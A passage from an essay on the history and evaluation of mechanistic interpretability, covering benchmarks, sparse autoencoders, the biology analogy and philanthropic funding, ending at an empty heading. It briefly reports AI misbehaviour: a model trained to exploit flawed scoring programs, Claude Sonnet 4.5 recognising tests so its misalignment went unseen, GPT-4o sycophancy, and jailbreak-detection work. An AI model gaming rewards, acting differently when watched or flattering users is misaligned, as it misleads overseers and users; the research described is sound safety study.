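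MIB compares interpretability methods using tests that include Mary and John, arithmetic and school science questions. It has public leaderboards and a private set of test questions. One part ranks methods for finding circuits, where the field could show clear progress. On Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the best methods came within 0.01 of the ideal on the Mary and John task, the field's favourite example, while random circuits were 0.74 away. On the harder science questions, the best method was still 0.18 away.

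The other part of MIB tests whether researchers can find where a model stores one step of its reasoning. When a person adds 17 and 25, for example, she carries a one. A researcher might propose that certain features in the model hold this carried one. The test then replaces the values of those features with their values from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the proposal is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. None of the methods did well on this example, possibly because the models don't add this way.

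Methods did better at finding where models stored the answer to an easy science question. On Gemma 2, an open model from Google, a method that learned directions for this purpose succeeded 88 percent of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 82 percent for selected neurons and 70 percent for selected SAE features. Mueller and colleagues concluded that SAE features were generally no better than neurons. Anthropic had found in 2023 that people could interpret SAE features much more easily than neurons. The two findings are compatible, because a feature may be easy to label and still not be where a model keeps a particular piece of information.

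Later that year, other researchers competed to improve on MIB's results. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods worked well for finding circuits, as did leaving out components whose effects were unstable.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with methods that have little or nothing to do with interpretability. It takes 500 concepts for each setting from the published labels of SAE features for Gemma 2. The two tasks are detecting whether a text contains a concept and steering the model to work the concept into its answers, as Golden Gate Claude did with the bridge.

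For detection, the score is the chance that a text containing the concept ranks above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is an average that falls sharply if any one rating is low. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so an answer that mentions the concept in every sentence and ignores the question scores 0.

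| Method in AxBench | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Wu and colleagues' own method, trained on labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

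Much of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from their labels, since using labelled examples to pick the feature raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that automatic labelling tends to produce shallow descriptions, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor results. But counting words did about as well as this improved method, and choosing a better feature for detection didn't improve steering.

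The most direct reply came from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*. They argued that prompting is a slightly unfair comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions. Instead of using automatic labels, they matched features to the tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had put on their posts, such as "baseball". They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. SAEs still did worse than prompting after these changes, but they came close to LoRA, a common way of retraining a model with little compute, which had scored 0.615 in AxBench.

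Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches after filtering out features that seemed unlikely to steer well. Their result shows that some SAE features are good for steering, but not how well a typical one works. It also weakens the case for SAEs in one respect, because their method depends on labelled data, and the main attraction of SAEs was that they could find features without it.

### How reliable the scores are

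David Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, later tested the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin ran the same measures five times on the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) with different random choices. On one test of whether ideas are separate, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. On this test and the one for removing gender bias, scores fell during training when Chanin removed 500 features at a time, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin recommended that researchers stop using both tests to evaluate SAEs.

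Chanin then trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those were the old reconstruction measures. On several of the others, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs. Researchers usually make this kind of small comparison when they tune a method, so some of the improvements they have reported may be luck. The best alternative to the reconstruction measures was a test that used 113 datasets instead of the original five, which suggests that more data could fix some of the trouble.

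A separate study suggests that a good reconstruction score does not show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) reports tests on artificial activations built from known features. Three of the four leading SAE designs reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. Real models may differ, but nobody can run this check on them because their true features are unknown.

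### Google DeepMind changes course

By early 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, had spent much of the previous year on SAEs. In March the team published research notes that it hadn't considered a good fit for a paper. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had asked whether SAEs would help detect that a user wants something harmful, a task that people outside interpretability care about. They trained their detectors on some kinds of request and tested them on others, including new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

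Researchers compared SAE features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. They expected the SAEs to do better on unfamiliar requests, since a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Instead, the linear probe did better, scoring above 0.999 on the new requests, where guessing would score 0.5. Single SAE features couldn't fit even the training examples well. Groups of about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse on the new requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

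SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data that the researchers might otherwise have missed. One of the best features for separating harmful requests from harmless ones responded to question marks, and the researchers then found that only the harmless examples contained questions. Fixing this also helped the linear probe, which made the comparison a little unfair to SAEs.

Smith and colleagues said they were lowering the priority of basic SAE research for the time being and speculated that the field had over-invested in it, though they didn't think SAEs were useless. They said their own experiment wouldn't have been enough to change their minds, and cited other negative results, including AxBench and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which reports that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting flaws in datasets. Nanda and Senthooran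 Rajamanoharan co-wrote both this study and Smith's, so the two aren't fully independent. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues wrote that they had easily fooled themselves, and that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong rival method.

Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who had helped design SAEBench, disagreed about what the DeepMind experiment showed, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not have produced a better detector. The experiment tested whether classifiers handle unfamiliar cases better when they rely on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. He would have accepted a test in which people used their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier should ignore, as he and colleagues had done to remove gender bias from a classifier. Marks acknowledged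 that a simpler method, deleting gendered words, had since done well on that task, which made their success less impressive.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on several failures, and that good uses should have been easier to find if SAEs were as valuable as people had hoped. Marks agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and exact list of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed. He had never expected that much, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. He also thought that when an ordinary method beats an SAE, people should often lower their estimate of interpretability as a whole, not just of SAEs.

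*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, described a broader change in the approach of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team had moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole networks. It now planned to choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and to measure progress with "proxy tasks" on existing models. It also recommended that researchers try the simplest methods first. The team said that in its 2024 work it could improve reconstruction scores but couldn't tell what a smaller error meant or how small the error needed to be.

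The team's main example came from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers reduced this awareness by subtracting a pattern from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best pattern came from comparing the activations for a single pair of prompts, and SAEs didn't improve on it.

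### What the numbers leave out

Researchers who kept to the older aim defended it on two grounds. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field is still finding simpler circuits that pass strict tests of faithfulness, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that people can almost never predict how a major breakthrough will be useful, and imagined Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance how their theories would change the world. This is a fair point about basic science, but it gives funders no way to distinguish promising research from research that is getting nowhere.

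By 2026 the pragmatic programme also faced the complaint that a metric can replace understanding as the goal. Interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of examining a model's internals, but on a proxy task they compete with people who can simply write a better prompt. If beating the prompt decides which projects continue, researchers will drop a project that revealed something new about a model but didn't raise the score. They may also keep one that raised the score for reasons nobody understands. The Sonnet 4.5 example illustrates the worry because the researchers got a valuable, more honest test result but, as Google DeepMind acknowledged, had a very incomplete picture of what the model was doing.

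Google DeepMind had warned that researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy task end up fitting its quirks, and gave the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now". It also argued that a proxy task can test understanding. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to discover it. Testing a prediction that could turn out to be wrong would count as well, which is fairly close to what Olah and colleagues wanted in 2020, when they preferred falsifiable claims to benchmarks. But in the hidden-goal study, Marks reported that searching the model's training data, which doesn't require interpretability, was a strong rival method.

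Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field most lacks criteria for evaluation. They propose judging research by whether it helps people make decisions outside interpretability. An outsider could assess this more easily than a reconstruction score. But this standard would also count against research whose uses are years away, and much of the case for funding interpretability rests on such research.

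### Benchmarks and funders

Neither the benchmark papers nor the debates about SAEs report a funder changing its mind because of a score. The papers do show that Open Philanthropy grants supported researchers behind SAEBench, MIB and AxBench, and that OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grant Program supported a contributor to MIB. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of interpretability, therefore helped pay for measurements that made SAEs, one of the field's most popular methods, look worse. It is unclear from the acknowledgements whether the funder asked for benchmarks or supported researchers who then decided to build them.

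The scores affected resources most clearly inside a company, when Google DeepMind's team moved its own effort away from SAEs. The researchers made that decision themselves, based on their own tests and other people's. ICML accepted SAEBench that year, so work on SAEs could still get into the best conferences, and the team wasn't just following what was easiest to publish.

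## Treating neural networks as objects of natural science

Interpretability researchers were arguing about how to judge their work long before SAEBench and AxBench. In the 2020 essay *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed using the standards of natural science. Researchers would observe and experiment on a trained network as a biologist studies an organism, and would ask first whether a claim about it was true. The comparison also tied a young field to respected sciences, which may have helped it with academics and funders.

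### Microscopes and cells

The essay begins with the microscope, which let people see cells. They had studied plants and animals for centuries, but cells gave them a new kind of object to study and eventually a new science. Olah and colleagues thought that pictures of what neurons respond to might be doing something similar, on a smaller scale, for neural networks. They wanted to spend thousands of hours going through a network neuron by neuron, or even weight by weight, while most interpretability researchers wanted a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour.

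They modelled their argument on Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that it is both a separate entity and a building block. Schwann also claimed that cells form much as crystals do, which was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues saw value in stating a strong claim even if it might go the way of the crystals, and they offered three speculative ones:

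- Features are the basic units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in the activations.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

They called the last claim universality, and said their programme could survive in a reduced form without it. If every species had cells with completely different contents, biologists would study the cells of a few important species and ignore the rest. If every network were different, interpretability researchers would likewise have to pick a few models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year".

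### A field without a paradigm

Olah and colleagues also drew on Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, a classic study of how sciences develop. In what Kuhn called normal science, researchers agree on what they are studying, which methods to use and what counts as a good result. Without that agreement, they struggle to be productive. Tom McGrath of DeepMind had pointed out that interpretability seemed to lack such agreement. Ian Goodfellow had said of the field in an interview, "I don't think we even have the right definitions."

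To evaluate interpretability work, researchers who came from deep learning tended to want a benchmark, while those who studied how people use computers wanted to test explanations on users. Olah and colleagues suggested making claims that an experiment could disprove. This is hard for a whole network, which is so complicated that people can't easily say which claims about it would be interesting. It is much easier for a circuit of a dozen features, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. But researchers learn little about the whole model from a claim about a dozen features. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break down claims about a model's behaviour into claims about circuits.

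Kuhn's account also helped the field explain itself to outsiders. It describes disagreement over how to evaluate research as typical of an early stage of a science, where a funder might otherwise see a bad sign. That may be right, but a funder can't use it to predict when the stage will end. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, including Olah, still called interpretability "pre-paradigmatic".

Olah and colleagues end the essay by admitting to "some anxiety in the interpretability community that we aren't taken very seriously". People worried that the research was too qualitative, or not scientific. They replied that scientists had made little use of the microscope for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was qualitative too, and it changed biology. But they chose this success with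 hindsight. Around 1900, astronomers also published careful drawings of canals on Mars that didn't exist. Hooke's discovery lasted because other people could test what he had seen.

### Seven arguments for one kind of neuron

Olah and colleagues tried to provide such tests for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. These neurons respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each prefers a different orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations.

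Three of the seven arguments, based on photographs, artificial drawings and rotated images, use classic methods of visual neuroscience, where researchers record from an animal's brain cells while it looks at things. A graph of how a cell's response changes as a shape rotates is called a tuning curve. A fourth argument uses feature visualization.

The remaining three arguments depend on the weights, which neuroscientists rarely have for a living brain. A curve detector gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. The weights between an earlier detector and a later one form a five-by-five grid, and when the two respond most to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace a curve. An earlier detector with the opposite orientation has negative weights there, so it suppresses the later one. When the researchers compared detectors for other orientations,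 the pattern rotated to match.

These arguments established that curves activate the neurons and that anything else that does so must be rare or have a weaker effect. Olah and colleagues thought the evidence met the standards of neuroscience as they understood them, and it is much better than a single attractive picture. But curve detectors were an easy case, because animals' brains were already known to contain them and anybody might have guessed that an image network would too.

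*High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a later article in the same series, described a feature that nobody had predicted. Fifteen neurons in InceptionV1 responded to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth areas on the other. This contrast often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The finding partly counters Casper's complaint that researchers choose behaviours they can already explain, though the feature was still a simple one in an early layer.

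### The biology of a language model

In March 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team applied the comparison to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared training to evolution because both are simple processes that produce very intricate mechanisms. They also compared features to cells but warned readers not to take this too literally, since biologists can say exactly what a cell is and nobody can yet do the same for a feature. Their examples included Dallas and the rhyming rabbit.

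Their main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a model gets from a particular prompt to its answer. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains the method. Researchers first train a replacement that imitates what the model's neurons compute, using 30 million features, few of them active at once. The imitation isn't perfect, so for each prompt they add correction terms that make up the difference but that nobody can interpret. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves between words, and treat them as fixed.

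The researchers then calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the activity of the others, which gives a graph with features as points and influences as lines. They remove the points and lines that hardly affect the answer and group related features by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treat it as a hypothesis about Claude and test it by changing the same features in Claude.

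For the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has a group of "Dallas" features that activates a "Texas" group. A "capital" group activates another group that makes the model likely to name a capital. Together, the Texas group and the group for naming a capital make "Austin" more likely. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas group in Claude, activity in the Texas group fell, activity in the group for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

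The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model reasons in two steps and uses a memorised shortcut at the same time. Biologists call this arrangement, in which one thing affects another both directly and through an intermediate, a coherent feedforward loop. Replacing Texas with California therefore showed that the intermediate step matters, but did not rule out a memorised answer.

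The tests are also not fully independent of the graph. To suppress a feature, the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any effects before that layer have to agree with the graph's direct connections. Lindsey and colleagues therefore relied most on changes in the words the model produced, which the procedure does not force to agree with the graph.

The graph was sometimes a poor guide to which features mattered. The team studied a version of the model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden goal of getting high scores from the flawed scoring programs used in training. One flaw was a supposed tendency to score recipes higher if they included chocolate. Asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features for the scoring programs' biases contributed only weakly, and features for recipes in general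 contributed most. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

Lindsey and colleagues said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a more useful figure than most circuit studies provide. They also called their examples "a biased sample", and they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed one of the gaps by explaining the attention patterns that the original graphs had taken as given.

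The unexplained three quarters matter a great deal for safety. Lindsey and colleagues said that finding nothing alarming in a model should reassure people only slightly, because the method could easily have missed a problem. They nevertheless thought qualitative studies were the best test of such a tool, just as people judge a microscope by what they discover with it. They believed they had found mechanisms nobody would have guessed, but acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement and that they had not written down their guesses beforehand.

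### Neuroscientists, physicists and a grant officer

Journalists took up the comparison with living things. In January 2026, *MIT Technology Review* published an article on it, which TechSpot summarised in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*. But the earliest evidence that the framing interested other scientists is in the acknowledgements of *Zoom In*.

Neuroscientists changed what Olah and colleagues measured. The researchers thanked about a dozen people for help with neuroscience, and said that neuroscientists had pointed out weaknesses in their methods. Brian Wandell, who studies human vision at Stanford, had criticised them in 2019 for not using tuning curves, and one of the essay's seven arguments uses these curves. They also thanked Bruno Olshausen, whose theory of how the brain represents images with a few active cells is a precursor of the sparse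 autoencoder. They had presented the ideas at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience in Berkeley before publishing.

The acknowledgements also name Daniel Dewey, the Open Philanthropy programme officer who had studied MIRI's research agenda in 2016, and Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, two of the four technical advisors for that review. Olah was another of the four. The leading interpretability researchers therefore already knew people who worked for or advised the field's main philanthropic funder, and wouldn't have needed a conference paper to get their attention. These connections don't show that comparing networks to cells persuaded anyone to make a grant.

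*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) argued at greater length for using the methods of brain science on AI. The team came from seven universities, including Cambridge, Oxford and Princeton. One member, Wes Gurnee, was then at MIT. By the following March he was at Anthropic and a core contributor to the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Academics from Harvard, MIT and Northeastern, including the physicist Max Tegmark, wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research.

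Some people who came from physics wanted a different kind of explanation. *Interpretability through two lenses*, a post on an AI safety forum, quotes the physicist William Bialek, who sees physics as a search for simple, universal principles and biology as partly a celebration of complexity. A physicist studying neural networks would hope to find something like the second law of thermodynamics, a general law that holds for all language models whatever their circuits, rather than trace one circuit after another as a biologist would. The post says that finding such a law will take some time.

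These names and affiliations are evidence of interest, not of funding. A professor can co-author a paper on open problems without receiving a grant to solve any of them. The distinction matters even more for research that shares interpretability's ideas but aims to explain brains. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) studied cells in the part of a mouse's brain that first processes what it sees. Sophia Sanborn, a co-author, had helped Olah and colleagues with the connections to neuroscience in *Zoom In*. But the study's funding paid for recordings from mice, so it can't count as money for understanding AI.

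The study bears on universality. The researchers trained a network to predict how each cell responds to an image, then used this "digital twin" to design images that should excite the cell but look different from one another. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used a similar method in 2017 to find the range of things that excite an artificial neuron. The researchers then showed the images to the same mice. On average, the varied images produced 75 percent of the response to the cell's best image, not far below the 85 percent the twin predicted.

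Many of the cells had a field of view in two parts, one that needed a fixed pattern and one that accepted any piece of a particular texture. In about three quarters of the cells, the second part also preferred finer detail. The neuroscientists wrote that this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors of image networks. In 2020 Olah and colleagues had hoped for a discovery like this, which they thought would be very strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that people might find these detectors in an animal after first finding them in a network. The match is good but incomplete, because *High-Low Frequency Detectors* doesn't describe neurons that accept any piece of a texture. The neuroscientists also ran their tests with the edges of objects on the digital twin, not on the mice.

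### Where the comparison with organisms breaks down

A neural network should be easier to study than an organism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability "The Strange Science". It relies on observation and experiment like a natural science, but it studies a mathematical object that people made. Researchers can measure every activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any part of the network at any time. Physicists usually look for mathematics to describe their observations, whereas interpretability researchers already have the mathematics and run experiments because they can't understand it.

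Complete information about a system helps less than one might expect. He and colleagues mention the worm *C. elegans*. Scientists mapped every neuron and connection in its tiny nervous system, but the map wasn't enough to explain how the worm behaves. Olah and colleagues made a similar point when they chose small circuits, because researchers who can see every weight in a network still don't know which ones are worth looking at.

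Organisms also stay the same long enough for scientists to spend careers on them, while language models are replaced quickly. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 and published a study of its internal mechanisms, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", five months later. The next Haiku model came out about a year after the October release. If findings applied only to the model studied, much of the research would soon be out of date. The value of the research, and of the money spent on it, therefore depends heavily on universality, the extent to which findings hold across models.

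The evidence for universality is mixed. In 2020 Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence, having seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several image networks, including some trained on different photographs. The mouse study adds to this evidence, but it also concerns simple image features. Networks trained on modular addition don't all use the same algorithm, and some of the heads that solve the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small behave differently in the next larger model. Lindsey and colleagues found that features that work the same way in several languages were more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. Researchers who study only small models could therefore miss some of what large ones do.

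Even InceptionV1, the field's best-studied network, may have been unusual. It contained the best-known example of a neuron that responded to two unrelated things, cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues had explained such neurons by superposition. Nick Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1. He blames flaws in the network's design, which overloaded its later layers, and weak tools, which made those layers look worse than they were. When he examined better-designed networks of the same size, trained on the same data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer, compared with almost none in InceptionV1.

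Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. It doesn't contradict Elhage and colleagues, who showed that superposition can happen in a network built to need it. But if he is right, the field mistook a peculiarity of one early network for a general property of networks, then spent years on sparse autoencoders partly to get around it. He is optimistic about what comes next and calls for "rapid normal science" on networks as they are, borrowing Kuhn's term for what a field does once it has a paradigm.

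Neuroscientists have their own reasons to object to the comparison. The Transmitter's *Reserve the term ‘model organism’ for biological systems* (2026), published on a neuroscience news site in November, argues that calling artificial networks model organisms disregards the explanatory power of shared evolutionary history. Biologists can learn about people from mice because the two species inherited much of their anatomy from the same ancestors. Two neural networks have no common ancestor, so if they contain the same circuit there must be another reason, such as similar training data, and researchers have to show that the circuit is the same before they can rely on it. The article's warning that the term may also distort funding priorities is a concern rather than a finding, but it shows that at least one scientist outside the field thinks the vocabulary can affect funding.

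### Molecules and weather

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, accepts that networks resemble natural systems but draws the opposite conclusion. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) was partly a response to Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, who had written a month earlier that interpretability might provide something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

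Hendrycks and Hiscott start from complex systems, which have huge numbers of weakly interacting parts. Scientists don't usually explain such systems from the smallest parts up. Meteorologists don't follow individual air molecules, and psychologists don't add up the contributions of single neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation will also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

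They support this with examples of disappointing results. Besides saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, they describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They found components that seemed to be responsible, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

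The argument about size is stronger against some aims than others. An attribution graph can explain one answer to one prompt without summarising the whole model. But certifying that a model will never do something terrible requires knowing how it responds to every prompt, including the strange ones, so the argument is very strong there. Lindsey and colleagues said much the same about their own method. The weather comparison is also less one-sided than it sounds. Forecasters don't track molecules, but their equations of air flow rest on what physicists worked out about smaller scales.

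He et al. propose combining the two approaches using a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr. Someone can describe a cash register by what it does (it adds), by the method it uses (it adds the last digits first and carries), or by the device that carries out the method. Marr thought a full explanation needs all three. He et al. find that interpretability researchers have worked mostly on the device, a focus Hendrycks also thinks is a mistake. He et al. don't conclude that this work should stop, because knowing how the parts work narrows down which methods the system could be using.

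Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which starts with patterns of activity across many neurons. It finds the patterns for properties like honesty and strengthens or weakens them. They acknowledge that Hendrycks has worked on it himself, so he isn't a neutral judge. They go too far in saying that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent", since the evidence on curve detectors has held up well. But they raise the question of money more directly than most critics. They want the attention given to mechanistic interpretability to depend on its track record rather than mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". They give no figures for how much those sentiments have influenced that attention.

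### Dismissal in 2025

The anxiety that Olah and colleagues described remained five years later. Goodfire and Anthropic organised a meeting in August 2025 on the next five years of interpretability, and the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts wrote a discussion paper for it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) says that people in the field were used to reactions ranging "from skepticism to dismissal". Potts and all four people he thanked for comments had worked on AxBench, so he knew the weaknesses of popular methods well.

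Some sceptics say that the best models are bound to be too complicated to understand. Potts answers that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed and built them and they are closed and deterministic, and biologists haven't given up on living things. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people designed the training procedure, not the mechanisms it produced. He has a better reply to those who think AI is engineering and can do without theory, comparing them to structural engineers who say they don't need models of the wind.

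Others told Potts that interpretability hadn't improved any models, and he lists cases where he thinks it had. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for explaining an image network's answers to find a network that set a record on a standard test. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, the mechanism that continues "Mr D" with "urs", led to better versions of a rival type of language model. He also counts informal analysis of how networks learn as interpretability, which makes his case easier to make, because nearly every improvement in machine learning would then qualify.

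Potts finds the objection that interpretability hasn't made AI safer the hardest to answer. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, and nobody used a circuit to find or explain it. Potts writes that he would have been convinced interpretability belonged with safety if it had played a real part, but he still had no success story to point to. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after he wrote, are a better candidate, but the researchers subtracted one simple pattern from the activations and didn't need to understand how the model worked.

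Potts still thinks that a company responsible for a risky model should invest in interpretability for the long term and rely on behavioural tests for now. He advises the field to do deeper theory, study things that people care about, improve more models and "diversify away from AI safety". He points to interpretability's value for linguistics and cognitive science, and reminds his colleagues that people thought number theory useless until it became the basis of modern encryption. A government science agency could fund interpretability for those reasons, but a foundation that only aims to make AI safer would have to believe that the science will one day help with that too.

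## How grant officers used papers, people and reputation

Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to fund interpretability for the sake of safety long before anyone could show that it made AI safer. It gave its reasons in 2021, when it invited proposals for alignment projects on deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks). It later published a list of people it had funded. The two documents cover the whole round except how Open Philanthropy chose among the applicants.

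### A call partly written by Chris Olah

Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead ran the round, which sought proposals on measuring risks, better ways of training models with human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. Bergal and Beckstead (2021) explained in *Interpretability* that Chris Olah had written that part of the call. Olah had advised Open Philanthropy during its 2016 review of MIRI and was by then a co-founder of Anthropic. Most of his examples came from the Circuits thread in Distill, to which he had contributed. Funders often ask leading researchers for this kind of help because few others know which questions are worth asking, but it meant that Olah's reputation had influenced the round before anybody applied.

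He argued for the research on safety grounds. Developers can test for problems they expect and correct them with human feedback, but they have no such plan for problems nobody anticipated. The worst of these would be a model that behaves well during training and pursues other goals afterwards. If researchers could turn a network's parameters into something like readable code, auditors could catch such problems the way engineers do in ordinary software.

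Olah offered one piece of evidence that this might work. Researchers had examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images to text, and found neurons for religion, mental health, pregnancy and other sensitive characteristics. A neuron for Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. Most research on bias at the time dealt with a few categories such as race and gender, so studying the neurons could reveal concerns that the usual tests might have missed.

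Applicants' methods had to map parameters to algorithms a person can follow, work on standard, widely used networks, and be able to find algorithms nobody had expected. The methods also needed a plausible route to explaining a whole network, given enough human effort. Olah preferred a rigorous explanation of a small part of a model to a looser explanation of all of it.

That preference suits conferences as well as funders, but the other conditions suit conferences less. Two of the field's best-known conference papers, both published after the call, would have had trouble meeting them. Wang and colleagues chose the Mary and John task because they could already state a method for it, and Nanda and colleagues studied a tiny network that nobody used for anything else.

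Olah came closest to arguing from publishable results when he recommended studying new features and circuits. He called this "comparatively low research risk" and a natural starting point for newcomers, because a researcher could reliably find a new feature, study the circuit behind it and end up with "a fairly interesting result". A doctoral student who needs a paper within a year would find that attractive. His other reasons were scientific. Practice with circuits would keep researchers from describing things that aren't really in the model, and features found in one network would often appear in others.

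Olah also set an aspirational goal of completely understanding one modern network. A researcher might do this by explaining what every neuron does, by accounting for every parameter, or by rebuilding the network by hand without looking at the original. Researchers had come closest with InceptionV1, explaining about 30 percent of its neurons. The largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered had about 50,000 parameters, while the language model GPT-3 had 175 billion. Part of Olah's case to the funder was that success with one network "might make society much more willing to invest" in reverse engineering.

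Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisors in 2016, replied within about a week. In *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*, Christiano (2021) supported the request for proposals on safety grounds. He thought that even a partial understanding of how models think could settle disputes about how they will behave, and would warn people before something went badly wrong. He had become much more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability over the previous four years, and he gave Olah a lot of the credit for championing it.

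Christiano advised newcomers to complete an earlier experiment by the Circuits researchers. They had switched off a set of curve detectors in InceptionV1, which lowered the network's accuracy by 3.3 percent, and a handwritten replacement had recovered about half of the loss. Christiano wanted somebody to recover all of it, which would be much stronger evidence of real understanding. His biggest concern was that the project would be "quite hard and not adequately appreciated", although he worried about this less than he would have a few years earlier. Reviewers may mark down a more careful version of a published result as unoriginal, so the research Christiano thought most informative was not the easiest to get credit for.

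### The awards

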